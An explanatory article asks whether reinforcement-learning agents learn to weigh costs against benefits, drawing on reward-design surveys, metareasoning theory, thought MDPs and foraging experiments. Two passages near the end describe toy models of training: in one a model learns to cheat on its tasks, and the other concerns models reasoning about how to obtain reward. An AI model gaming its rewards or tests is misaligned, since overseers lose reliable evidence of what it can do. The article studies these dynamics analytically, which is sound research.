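# Does weighing costs against benefits emerge in reinforcement-learning agents without being designed in?

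## What counts as weighing costs against benefits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. Everything outside the agent is its environment. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a single number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that the total reward it collects over time tends to rise. The agent does not need examples of correct behaviour. Engineers have applied the method to board games, robots, online pricing and language models.

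Reinforcement learning represents costs as negative rewards. A delivery robot might earn 1 for each parcel and lose a little for every second its motors run. If it ends up with a high total, its behaviour suits both the reward and the penalty, but the robot does not necessarily weigh one against the other. It may have learned a habit that keeps the penalty low without comparing the two.

### Reward, value and policy

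The rule that turns the agent's observations into actions is its policy. The value of a situation is the total future reward that the agent can expect from there if it goes on following its policy. In the standard notation, which *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) sets out, the value of situation $s$ under policy $\pi$ is

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\ \middle|\ s_0=s\right]$$

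Here $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over chance events. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is worth a little over a third of an immediate one.

Reward measures an agent's performance at the moment, while value measures it over the long run. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), an effective agent chooses by value. This is why it can accept a cost at all. The first step of a long errand brings only a loss, so a policy guided by immediate reward would never take it.

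Reinforcement-learning methods differ in whether the agent learns to predict its environment. A model-based agent learns a world model, which predicts the outcome and reward of each action, and uses those predictions to choose actions or generate extra practice. Dyna, which Richard Sutton published in 1991, is an influential early example according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A model-free agent has no world model and learns good actions, or the values of actions, directly from experience. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that a model-free agent may still train in a simulator containing a complete model of the environment, as long as the algorithm treats the simulator as a black box and never uses its probabilities to plan.

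The label "model-free" describes the training algorithm, and doesn't settle what the trained network does. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, trained agents with a model-free method and pointed out that a network with a memory could still have learned to do something like planning in its internal activity. It also matters when learning stops. Training changes the agent's parameters, but engineers usually freeze them at deployment, and the policy then stays the same whatever happens to the agent.

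### What the designer decides and what training decides

A hypothetical warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for fetching an object and loses 0.05 for each step it takes. By choosing these numbers, the designer has made one object worth 20 steps, so a longer trip is not worth making. But no line of the program measures a trip, multiplies its length by 0.05 and compares the result with 1. If the robot does anything like this, it learned to do so in training.

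"Without explicit design" can therefore mean that nobody chose the exchange rate, or that nobody programmed the procedure for applying it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, somebody nearly always chose the rate by writing the formula that gives the reward as a single number. (Whether one number can express every trade-off is disputed.) That leaves the procedure as the part that could emerge. The discount factor is also part of the designer's rate. At $\gamma = 0.99$, discounting shrinks the value of the object, which arrives at the end of the trip, more than the cost of the steps before it, so the break-even length drops from 20 steps to about 18. The rest of the example omits discounting.

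Designers often set such rates without working out what they imply. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, took published reward functions for self-driving cars and calculated how often a car could crash before each function would favour leaving it parked. The calculation looks for the probability $p$ of a successful trip at which

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

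where $G$ is the total reward for a drive. Suppose parking scores 0, success 1 and a crash −9. Then $p$ is 0.9, and the designer has in effect accepted nine successful trips as fair payment for one crash. Of the nine real reward functions that allowed a comparison, seven gave a higher total to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that never moves. None of the nine demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. An agent could apply a rate like that flawlessly and still drive appallingly, so a terrible trade-off is no proof that an agent cannot weigh.

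In practice, designers also influence the procedure. Of the 19 publications in the same survey, 13 used rewards that included hints about how to drive, such as a penalty for changing lanes, alongside the outcomes that anyone wanted. In all eight cases where the researchers described their design process, they had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. When people adjust the weight of a cost until the behaviour looks sensible, some of the judgment behind that behaviour is theirs.

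### Two robots with the same record

Back in the warehouse, suppose that training has produced two robots. One has memorised which shelves to visit. The other takes the length of a trip and the current step cost, which a display on the wall shows, multiplies them and goes if the result is below 1. Throughout training the display read 0.05. Both robots visit every shelf with a trip shorter than 20 steps and ignore the rest. They earn identical rewards, so the reward gives training no ground for producing one and not the other. (Networks may find one of the two easier to learn, but that is a fact about networks.)

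Now someone raises the step cost to 0.1 and updates the display, without retraining either robot.

| Length of trip | Net reward at 0.05 | Net reward at 0.1 | Memorising robot after the change | Comparing robot after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | +0.60 | +0.20 | goes | goes |
| 15 steps | +0.25 | −0.50 | goes | stays |
| 25 steps | −0.25 | −1.50 | stays | stays |

The comparing robot immediately stops making trips longer than 10 steps, but the memorising robot keeps making the 15-step trip to the shelf and loses half a point each time.

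*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of agency on this kind of difference. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because it would carry on as before if someone altered the heater to cool the room, although designers who knew of the alteration would have built it differently. In reinforcement learning, the paper reasons similarly that the frozen policy is generally not an agent but the training process is, because retraining in the changed world would produce a different policy. This use of "agent" is stricter than the usual one, which covers both robots, but the distinction between policy and training process fits the memorising robot, which did all its adjusting to the step cost in training.

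### Four claims about a trained agent

"It weighs costs against benefits" can mean several things, each of which needs different evidence. The weakest claim is cost sensitivity, meaning that behaviour shifts in the right direction when a cost changes. A robot that makes somewhat fewer trips when the cost is 0.1 than when it is 0.05 is cost-sensitive, even if it stops making them at the wrong distance.

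A near-optimal trade-off is behaviour close to the calculated optimum for the task, which here means a cut-off near 20 steps at the lower cost and near 10 at the higher. The memorising robot rules out a neat ranking, because it behaves optimally at a cost of 0.05 but does not change its behaviour when the cost changes. Optimality results are therefore much stronger evidence when they cover a range of costs.

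Internal comparison means that a computation inside the agent represents the costs and the benefits and compares them, so it is a claim about mechanism rather than behaviour. *Neural computations associated with goal-directed choice* (Rangel and Hare, 2010) describes what this would involve in a brain. The brain computes the value of the outcome and the cost of the action, subtracts the cost from the value to get an action value, and compares the values of the available actions. The paper gives the example of a hungry animal in a Y-shaped maze. One arm leads to a food the animal likes very much, but it has to swim to get there. The other arm is dry and leads to a food it likes less. The foods change every day. An animal that has learned the value of each arm by trial and error will choose the arm that is best on average, whereas one that estimates the costs and benefits afresh can choose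 the best arm each day.

It is hard to show from choices alone that such a computation exists. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that brains may not compute values by default, even when people and animals choose as if they did. They cite the economist Milton Friedman's example of a skilled billiards player who makes shots as if he had mastered geometry. They propose that brains could instead learn a policy directly, without calculating values, as some reinforcement-learning algorithms do. They accept that a brain can compute values when it needs to.

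Researchers can test whether an artificial network weighs costs against benefits or only behaves as if it does, because they can both read and change the network's activity. They train a probe, a simple model that extracts a given piece of information from the activity, and then alter the activity to see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used directions found by probes to push a model-free agent into forming and carrying out worse plans. This is evidence that the agent used the information the probes found, whereas the probes alone would have shown only that it was present.

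Stated weighing, which applies to language models, is written reasoning that names costs and benefits and compares them. If the written comparison determines the choice, this is the strongest claim of all, since anyone can read the comparison. The text alone doesn't show that it does, because a model could list sensible pros and cons and act on something else. Researchers can test this by editing the reasoning or the costs in it and checking whether the choice changes.

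### Changing a cost after training

A basic test, based on the warehouse example, is to change a cost after training and see whether behaviour adjusts at once. Psychologists use a similar test, devaluing a reward, to tell an animal's goal-directed actions from its habits. The test only works if the agent can find out about the change. Without the display, the comparing robot would fail too, even though it can compare. An experimenter can display the cost, state it in words to a language model, or let an agent with a memory discover it as it acts.

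Most learners eventually adjust to a changed reward if training continues, so the speed of adjustment matters. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) measures how long this takes. An agent learns to head for the better of two exits, which give rewards of 4 and 2. The experimenters then cut the 4 to 1 and let the agent discover this only from starting points near that exit, from which it cannot reach the rest of the map. Afterwards they put it back in the middle and count how much more training it needs before it heads for the exit worth 2. In a simple grid, a model-based planner needed none, while Sarsa, a standard model-free method, needed a fair amount. MuZero, a model-based system with record scores on Atari games, beat Sarsa on a version of the test with a car on a hill but still did not adjust immediately.

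A world model evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will adapt when rewards change. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, found the same weakness in PlaNet and DreamerV2, two other model-based systems of the period. They also compared three small model-based learners that did about equally well on the original task, and only one adapted. One of the two that failed recalculated values only for its current location, so the reduced reward changed its values only near the exit.

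An agent could pass the test through several mechanisms. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a learner that stores which situations tend to follow from each starting point and combines that record with up-to-date rewards. It adapts when a reward changes but fails when the routes change. In the warehouse, such a learner would be a robot that has memorised the length of every trip and multiplies it by the step cost on the display. It would still compare costs with benefits, using remembered lengths. Doubling the step cost would not reveal that the lengths were memorised, but moving a wall so that an 8-step trip became a 25-step one would.

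Passing the test is even weaker evidence of weighing if the robot has trained on many visible costs. Suppose the display had shown 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10 on different days of training. The break-even trip lengths are 50, 25, about 17, 12.5 and 10 steps. A robot could learn those five pairs and draw straight lines between them. At 0.05, a cost it never saw in training, its cut-off would be about 21 steps instead of the correct 20, and most experimenters would pass it. At 0.2, the correct cut-off is 5 steps. Extending the last straight line gives a cut-off below zero, so the robot would refuse even a 2-step trip that earns a net 0.6. If it instead kept the last cut-off it learned, it would still make 10-step trips and lose 1 on each.

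Mao and colleagues designed their tests to check whether an agent had over-fitted, meaning that its behaviour was tied too closely to the cases it trained on. In their simulated world, one agent could help another by crossing a strip of desert where no fruit grows, and the width of the strip set the cost. Agents trained on a width of 0 and the odd widths from 1 to 15, and were tested on even widths from 0 to 20, so some test widths fell between the training widths and some beyond them. An agent could succeed at the widths in between by following a smooth curve fitted to the training cases. Success well beyond the training range is harder to achieve this way, though a curve of the right shape would manage it. Researchers would then have to look inside the network to tell whether the agent was following such a curve or comparing costs with benefits.

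## What theory predicts about agents that maximise reward

Comparing costs with benefits takes time, which is usually a cost as well. A robot that works out whether a trip is worth making sets off later than one that has memorised the answer. Whether training should favour the comparing robot therefore depends partly on whether its decisions are better by enough to make up for the delay. Computer scientists had a theory of this trade-off well before anyone trained large networks by trial and error.

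### When thinking is worth the delay

Around 1990 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of metareasoning, which means reasoning about how much to reason. They treated each step of thought, or computation, as an action with its own cost and benefit. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, explain the scheme with a chief executive who can close some factories now or first spend a week running a simulation. Closing the factories is the default, the action that currently looks best. The simulation is useful only if it might lead the executive to do something better. Its net value is

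$$V(S) = \Delta(S) - TC(|S|)$$

where $\Delta(S)$ is the expected gain from replacing the default with whatever the executive would choose after computation $S$, and $TC(|S|)$ is the cost of the time it takes. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the simulation turns up a plan worth 10 million more than closing the factories. Its expected benefit is 3 million, so it is worth running if a week's delay costs 2 million but not if the delay costs 4 million. Under Russell and Wefald's rule, the agent keeps performing the computation with the highest expected net value until none has a positive one, and then takes the action that looks best.

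The formula assumes that a delay does the same harm whichever action the agent takes. To keep the calculation manageable, Russell and Wefald also assumed, when scoring each computation, that the agent would have to act immediately after it. In *Selecting Computations* (2012), Hay, Russell and colleagues show that this second assumption makes an agent stop computing too early, because it often takes more than one computation to change a decision.

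In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between a familiar option that succeeds half the time and an unfamiliar one that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with each rate equally likely. Before choosing, it can simulate the unfamiliar option, but each simulation reduces its reward. After one simulated success, the unfamiliar option has a 56% chance of succeeding, so it looks better. One more simulation cannot reverse the choice, since a second success would confirm it and a failure would leave the two options level. The one-step rule, which considers only the next simulation, therefore gives it no value. But two failures in a row would reverse the choice, so the best policy is to continue if the reduction in reward is small enough. If each simulation reduces the reward by 0.005, continuing until successes and failures differ by two raises the expected success rate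 by about 0.022, while the simulations reduce the reward by about 0.013 on average.

The definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids the problem. There, the value of a computation is the improvement the agent can expect if it performs the computation and then goes on thinking as well as possible, minus the cost of the whole sequence. The paper sets this up as a decision problem in which the agent's situation is what it currently believes, the available actions include computations, and each computation earns a negative reward equal to its cost. In that form, deciding when to stop thinking is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, and an agent could in principle learn the answer by trial and error. (Psychologists apply a similar idea to people under the name resource-rational analysis.)

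Early systems that weighed costs against benefits did so because programmers designed them to, not because they learned to. A clear example is the Othello program described in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989), which chose which lines of play to examine by estimating how useful each would be. It soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

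Deciding which computations are worth doing is itself a computation, and Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that it is often harder than the original problem. They proposed judging the whole program instead, and calling an agent bounded-optimal if no other program its hardware can run would do better. They deliberately did not require the program to reason. If the step cost in the warehouse never changes, a memorised list of shelves produces the same trips as comparing costs with benefits and takes less computation, so a bounded-optimal robot might well use the list.

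### A model in which thinking earns nothing

In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Josiah Hanna and Nicholas Corrado asked when ordinary model-free training would produce thinking. They extended the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a task's situations, actions, rewards and discounting. Their "thought MDP" adds thought states, thought actions and a rule for how thought actions change the thought state.

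At each step the agent takes either an ordinary action, which can change the situation and earn reward, or a thought action, which changes only the agent's thought state and earns no reward. Ordinary actions don't change the thought state. The policy depends on both the situation and the thought state, so a thought can alter what the agent does next. In a language model, the situation is the question and the answer so far, and the thought state is the ungraded reasoning text.

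Thinking carries no explicit penalty in this model, but it delays rewards. At a discount factor of 0.9, each thought reduces the value of all later rewards by a tenth. Hanna and Corrado assume that a given thought in a given state always has the same result, and that the agent can always reach some positive reward. They also rule out negative rewards, because an agent facing a certain loss could otherwise think forever to postpone it. This excludes explicit penalties like the warehouse robot's step penalty. The model also assumes that the environment does not change while the agent thinks, which is more realistic for a board game than for driving.

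Under these assumptions, the best possible policy never thinks. Suppose that it did, and took $k$ thoughts in situation $s$ before acting. If $\tau$ is its thought state at the start and $\tilde\tau$ the one in which it finally acts, then

$$v(s,\tau) = \gamma^k\, v(s,\tilde\tau)$$

With two thoughts at a discount factor of 0.9, the agent gets only 0.81 of the value it would have had if it had acted at once in the same way. Nothing prevents the policy from doing exactly that, so it could do better and was not optimal after all. (At a discount factor of 1 delay is free, and the proof no longer works.)

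The chief executive cannot take this shortcut, because the right decision depends on the simulation's result. A thought in a thought MDP only moves the agent from one set of habits to another, without giving it new information. In the proof, the policy can store the right action for every situation in advance, so the optimal agent is in effect the memorising robot with unlimited memory. Hanna and Corrado suggest that thinking might be more useful to an agent with limited capacity, but they leave that case for later work.

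### Why thinking can still appear in training

Training does not start from the best policy. Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, an idealised form of reinforcement learning that repeats two steps. The algorithm calculates the value of the current policy in every state, and then switches each state to whichever action looks best given those values. Their Theorem 5 concerns the moment when this procedure replaces an ordinary action with a thought. For that to happen, the thought's discounted value has to beat every ordinary action $a$:

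$$\gamma\, v_\pi(s,\tau') > q_\pi(s,\tau,a)$$

Here $\tau'$ is the thought state that the thought leads to, and $q_\pi(s,\tau,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and following the current policy afterwards. The current policy must therefore already do better from $\tau'$ than from $\tau$.

Suppose the best ordinary action is worth 0.5, and one thought would raise the value of acting to 0.6. At a discount factor of 0.9, thinking first is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is more than 0.5, so the agent should think. If a second thought would raise the value from 0.6 to 0.65, thinking again is worth 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585, which is less than 0.6, so the agent should act. At this discount factor, the agent should think only when a thought would raise the value of acting by more than about 11%.

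The threshold depends on the discount the designer chooses. If a thought takes a tenth as long as an action, Hanna and Corrado suggest discounting it by $\gamma^{1/10}$, which is about 0.99 here. The second thought then has a value of about 0.643, which makes it worthwhile.

This is the same calculation as Russell and Wefald's, with discounting as the penalty for delay, but repeated rounds of policy iteration avoid the one-step rule's mistake. For example, a first thought might leave the value at 0.5 but make possible a second that raises it to 0.7, with each thought discounting the value by a factor of 0.9. In the first round, the agent learns to take the second thought after the first, which makes the state between them worth 0.63. In the next round, the first thought is worth 0.567, more than the 0.5 from acting at once.

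However, the training algorithm compares 0.54 with 0.5, while the policy it produces only has to think in some states and act in others. An agent could therefore stop thinking at exactly the right moment without representing either number.

Hanna and Corrado illustrate the theorem with a row of ten positions and a goal at the right-hand end. The agent initially walks away from the goal in one thought state and straight to it in the other. After one round of policy iteration, an agent in the first state thinks before it walks, switching to the second state. After four rounds it still does this when it is far from the goal but walks directly when it is near, because the improved habit spreads back from the goal one position at a time, and after ten rounds it walks directly from every position without thinking.

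Thinking was a temporary way of using a skill the policy already had. If both thought states had started with the same bad habit, the agent would have gained nothing by switching between them, and thinking would not have appeared. Whether thinking appears therefore depends on the starting policy.

An agent's initial behaviour also affects how easily it discovers reward. Suppose its usual habit reaches the goal at least once in 1,000 attempts, and the habit triggered by a thought reaches it at least once in 20. Another of Hanna and Corrado's results shows that having the thought available lowers an upper bound on the difficulty of learning the task if the agent tries the thought more than once in 50 attempts. This result assumes that actions have predictable effects and that the agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal.

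### Four agents in a grid

Hanna and Corrado built a 5 × 5 grid to test whether thinking would emerge in a network that learns from experience. The agent can move in four directions or output the letter A, B or C, and the letters have no effect on the grid. The network first learned by imitating a demonstrator that repeatedly picked A or B at random and walked to the matching corner, bottom right for A and top left for B. The network's input included its own past outputs, so a letter could trigger the matching walk. Reinforcement learning then trained the network on a new task, with a reward of 1 for visiting the bottom-right corner and then the top-left one, and 0 for anything else.

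The four agents either had or lacked the imitation stage, and either could or could not output letters.

| Imitation stage | Letters available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Learned much faster than the others |
| Yes | No | Began to learn, but needed many more rounds |
| No | Yes | Did not learn |
| No | No | Did not learn |

Letters were useless without earlier training to give them a meaning. The agent that had the training but no letters learned to move down two or three times in a row instead, which tended to set off the walk to the bottom-right corner. Such sequences are harder to discover than a single letter.

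The fastest agent spent about 30% of its steps on letters at first and about 15% by the end, or roughly two letters per episode. When Hanna and Corrado watched a trained agent, it output A, walked to the bottom right, output B and walked to the top left. The best policy would have made the same trip without the letters. Training had not found that policy by the end, so the proof that optimal agents never think would have been a poor guide to this agent's behaviour. However, the agent may not have weighed costs against benefits, since the experiment did not vary the cost of a letter and a fixed routine of outputting A and later B would have earned the same reward.

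Hanna and Corrado also checked whether language models meet the condition in Theorem 5, that a thought improves what the current policy does next. They asked 11 open models to add five four-digit numbers. When asked for the answer directly, the models were right at most 7% of the time. When the prompt included intermediate steps, accuracy ranged from 29% to 96%. Those steps contained the correct partial sums, so the test shows that good thoughts help these models, but not that the models would produce good thoughts on their own. Hanna and Corrado did not train the models to see whether they would start to think more.

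What would count as a thought action is less obvious outside language. One candidate is the way some networks trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban pace back and forth before committing to a plan.

### An agent that can run out of budget

In thought MDPs, delay is the only cost. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, studied agents that can also suffer losses. Each agent has a budget, which might represent money or a customer's patience. Rewards add to it and losses reduce it. If it reaches zero, the process ends and the agent earns nothing more. Since the agent cannot lose more than it has, an outcome with reward $R$ counts as $\max(-b, R)$ when the budget is $b$.

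Their example is an assistant whose user will leave if satisfaction runs out. A satisfied user is worth 10 points, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. Asking the user for more detail always leaves them neutral. A moderate answer satisfies the user 90% of the time and dissatisfies them the other 10%. A very detailed answer satisfies the user 95% of the time but leaves them very dissatisfied the other 5%.

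| Action | Expected reward with full losses | Expected reward with a budget of 10 | Chance that the user stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Moderate answer | 9 − 2 = 7 | 9 − 1 = 8 | 90% |
| Very detailed answer | 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 | 9.5 − 0.5 = 9 | 95% |

The moderate answer is best when losses are counted in full. But an agent with a budget of 10 and only one reply left maximises its reward by giving the very detailed answer, because 90 of the 100 points it might lose would not count against it. In the last round, the very detailed answer gives the higher reward at any budget below 50.

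If more replies remain, driving the user away also loses everything the agent could have earned later. Suppose, for simplicity, that keeping the user is worth a further $V$ points whatever the budget. With a budget of 10, asking for detail is then worth $1 + V$ and giving the very detailed answer is worth $9 + 0.95V$, so asking is better once $V$ exceeds 160. The same reward function therefore makes the best policy risky when the conversation is about to end and cautious when it is far from over. In Jarne Ornia and colleagues' full calculation, which includes changes in the budget, the risky choice stops being optimal at low budgets somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

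Theorems by Jarne Ornia and colleagues give more general conditions. With a large enough budget, the best policy simply maximises expected reward. At low budgets, it picks the safest action if the extra chance of survival is worth more than the immediate reward it sacrifices, with a margin for how much future reward depends on the budget. Close to the end, with very little budget left, it ranks actions only by their good outcomes, however bad the others are. The researchers call this last pattern "risk seeking", although economists usually define the term by the shape of a person's preferences over gains and losses.

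The cap also means that a larger penalty would not stop the agent from choosing the reckless answer. If the designer changes the penalty for a very dissatisfied user from −100 to −1,000, an agent with a budget of 10 can still lose only 10, so its choice does not change. The designer would have to make a safe alternative more attractive, for example by raising the reward for a neutral user above 9. This works because asking for detail never produces a very dissatisfied user. If every action carried some risk of that outcome, no adjustment of the rewards could be guaranteed to prevent it.

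The designer chooses the relative weight of good and bad outcomes in the reward, but the rule for ending the process changes the weight they effectively have for the agent. In that sense, a trade-off can emerge that nobody intended, even though nobody wrote caution or recklessness into the reward. The agent need not have learned to weigh costs against benefits, since it could memorise the best action for each budget and number of rounds left.

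Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume that the agent knows the probability of every outcome, has only one kind of resource and finds the best policy without error. Their theorems do not cover learning. A trained agent that rarely ran low on budget might never learn what to do when it did.

### Which agent training finds

When a memorising agent and a comparing agent earn the same reward, the reward cannot decide between them, but the starting point can. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026) show how. In these models a policy is a set of probabilities over a few options, and each training step changes the score behind option $i$ in proportion to

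$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the option's current probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. Suppose a network approaches its task by memorising 20% of the time, by comparing 10% of the time and in some useless way the remaining 70%. The first two approaches earn 1 and the third earns 0, so the average is 0.3. Memorising gets a push of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and comparing gets 0.07. Both become more common, but memorising pulls further ahead, and Geodesic prove that the ratio between them keeps growing. Even if they start level, a few lucky samples early in training can put one of them in front.

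Unequal rewards change the outcome, though sometimes slowly. Geodesic simulate a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly and can cheat on all of them. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model first learns to solve tasks honestly and switches to cheating only after further training. In this simple setting, the behaviour with the highest reward always wins eventually, as long as training uses exact averages rather than estimates from a limited number of samples. If comparing costs and benefits earned slightly more than memorising, it would therefore win too, but engineers might stop training long before then. Geodesic present the models as aids to intuition, not as proof that large language models learn this way.

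Another toy model from 2026, *Physics of RL*, asks what might give explicit reasoning the advantage. It concerns reward-seeking, meaning that a model habitually reasons about how to obtain reward and acts on that reasoning. The alternative is a "local skill", a set of habits that work in a particular training environment, which at the extreme could be a memorised table of good actions. If the model reasons about reward in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, its expected reward is

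$$p\,s + (1-p)\,l$$

where $s$ is its average score when it reasons about reward and $l$ its average score when it does not.

Suppose that the model reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts ($p$), and that it scores 0.6 with this reasoning ($s$) and 0.3 with the local skill ($l$). The reasoning becomes more common because it scores better. But the model gets 99% of its practice without it, so the local skill may reach the same score while the reasoning is still rare. The reasoning can still become dominant if it starts with a higher score and the local skill improves slowly. It can also become dominant without a higher starting score, if it improves quickly enough once the model begins to use it.

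Training in many environments can favour reasoning about reward over local habits. If the reasoning carries over from one environment to the next and the habits do not, each new environment gives the agent more useful practice at reasoning. In the model's simulations, reasoning that is rarer at the start needs more environments to become dominant. The relationship is close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

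These results depend on the strong assumptions that an attempt either counts as reward-seeking or does not, that both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score, and that practice at one never improves the other. The post's author cautions against taking the details too seriously and proposes testing the idea on small language models in which researchers can measure or set the starting frequency and the difference in scores.

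Reasoning about reward is also narrower than weighing costs against benefits. The robot that compares costs with benefits needs to know the length of a trip and the cost of a step, but not how its training works. The author notes that the same mathematics could describe other patterns of thought that help across enough of training, and a commenter gives the example of arithmetic, which probably transfers well without involving reward-seeking. By the same reasoning, training a robot in many warehouses with different layouts and step costs should favour comparison over memorised lists of shelves, if comparison transfers better.

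Another commenter objected that the model should include a penalty for explicit reasoning, which the author leaves out. If each thought delayed the reward by one step, with a discount factor of 0.9, reasoning would have to improve the result by more than 11% per thought to be worth using, and that improvement would shrink as the network's habits got better.

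## Tasks where the best trade-off is known: foraging and trading

Theory doesn't establish how close an agent trained on an actual task gets to the best trade-off between costs and benefits. To measure that, researchers need a task whose best trade-off they can calculate. Ecologists can calculate it for foraging, where an animal must decide when to leave a dwindling food supply, and financial mathematicians have solved some trading problems exactly. Researchers have trained agents on both kinds of task and compared their behaviour with the calculated answer.

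### The marginal value theorem

A bird eating berries from a bush finds them more slowly as it empties the bush. The benefit of leaving for a full bush is more food per minute once it arrives, and the cost is the travel time, when it eats nothing. Ecologists call each bush a patch, and deciding when to leave one is the patch-foraging problem.

The ecologist Eric Charnov published a solution in 1976, the marginal value theorem. The forager should leave when the reward rate in its patch falls to the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time. Staying longer raises that average while the patch's rate is above it and lowers it once the patch's rate falls below.

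Suppose that a patch pays $e^{-0.01n}$ per step after $n$ steps, so the reward starts at 1 and falls by about 1% per step. If the forager stays $n$ steps in every patch and travels for $T$ steps between them, its average reward per step is

$$R(n) = \frac{1-e^{-0.01n}}{0.01\,(n+T)}$$

The best time to leave is when $e^{-0.01n} = R(n)$, which rearranges to

$$e^{0.01n} - 1 = 0.01\,(n+T)$$

*Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging* (Kilpatrick and El Hady, 2026) derives the same condition for a forager that circulates among patches that recover between visits. If travel takes 50 steps, the best stay is about 86 steps. The forager then collects about 57.7 units of reward per 136-step cycle, an average of 0.42 per step, and the patch also yields 0.42 per step at the moment the forager leaves. If travel takes 100 steps, the best stay is about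 115 steps. Making every patch ten times as rich would not change either stay, because the current and average rates would both rise tenfold.

| Steps in each patch | Average reward, 50 steps of travel | Average reward, 100 steps of travel |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.393 | 0.262 |
| 86 | 0.424 | 0.310 |
| 100 | 0.421 | 0.316 |
| 115 | 0.414 | 0.318 |
| 150 | 0.388 | 0.311 |

The averages hardly change when the stay is close to the best length. A forager that always stayed 100 steps would ignore the travel cost and still earn more than 99% of the maximum in both environments. A high score is therefore poor evidence of good leaving decisions, and researchers have to measure how long the agent stays. The small differences in reward also give an agent little incentive to learn to adjust its stays to the travel cost. Kilpatrick and El Hady found a similar tolerance in a model of a forager that starts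 with uncertain beliefs about its patches. Different starting beliefs changed the forager's error in estimating a patch's richness after one visit by a factor of 21, but its long-run reward by at most 4.4%.

A forager can also follow the theorem without calculating an average. In Kilpatrick and El Hady's model, when patches are similar, it is best to leave after eating a certain number of items. When their richness varies by more than about a quarter, it is better to leave after a long enough gap without finding anything. Many species behave roughly as the theorem predicts (*Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*), but that does not show which rule they use.

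### Model-free foragers in a 3D world

*Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) tested whether model-free training would produce this behaviour. Each agent moved around a flat simulated world, 32 metres square, with two domed patches. A fresh patch gave a reward of 1/30 per step, and the reward decayed at 0.01 per step, as in the example above. The agent received no reward outside the patches, and entering one patch immediately restored the other. Patches faded from white to black as their reward fell, so the agent could see how much reward its patch was giving. Its sensor also measured the distance to objects in view.

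The agents had to learn how to walk and turn as well as when to leave a patch. Each network included 256 memory units, which carry information from one step to the next. Wispinski and colleagues trained 12 agents, three at each of four discount factors, for about 120 million steps each. In each training episode, they set the distance between the patches at random from 5 to 12 metres. They then tested every agent on 50 episodes at each distance of 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres.

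The agents left a patch after about 122 steps on average and took about 58 steps to reach the other one. They stayed about 9.6 steps longer for every extra metre between the patches, so they were taking travel distance into account.

Wispinski and colleagues calculated the theorem's optimal leaving time as the point when a patch's reward would fall to the average that the agent itself earned. This separates the decision to leave from skill at walking, since a slow walker has a lower average and should stay longer. It is also slightly lenient, because an agent that stays too long lowers its own average and so makes its calculated optimum later. In the idealised example, an agent that stayed 115 steps when the best stay was 86 would move its optimum to about 88. By this measure, the agents stayed 15.8 steps too long on average.

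However, the theorem weights present and future rewards equally, whereas the agents were trained to maximise discounted rewards. Leaving postpones the next reward, so discounting makes it worthwhile to stay longer. In the idealised case with 50 steps of travel, a discount factor of 0.999 lengthens the best stay from 86 steps to about 88, and a factor of 0.99 to about 109. An agent that left after 86 steps would therefore be leaving too early to maximise the discounted reward it was trained on.

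Wispinski and colleagues estimated the discounted optimum by simulation. At each point in a visit, they compared leaving immediately with collecting one more step of reward first, and followed each choice with 5,000 steps of regular foraging. On average, the agents stayed only 0.9 steps longer than this optimum, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As expected, agents with discount factors closer to 1 came closer to the theorem's original answer. Most of the apparent overstaying therefore came from the designers' choice of discount factor.

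The figure of 0.9 averages over errors in opposite directions. The agents stayed too long when the patches were 6 or 8 metres apart and left too early when they were 12 metres apart. Their stays were statistically indistinguishable from the discounted optimum only at 10 metres. They adjusted to distance in the right direction but not far enough. The average reward changes little near the best stay, so training may have given the agents little incentive to correct this.

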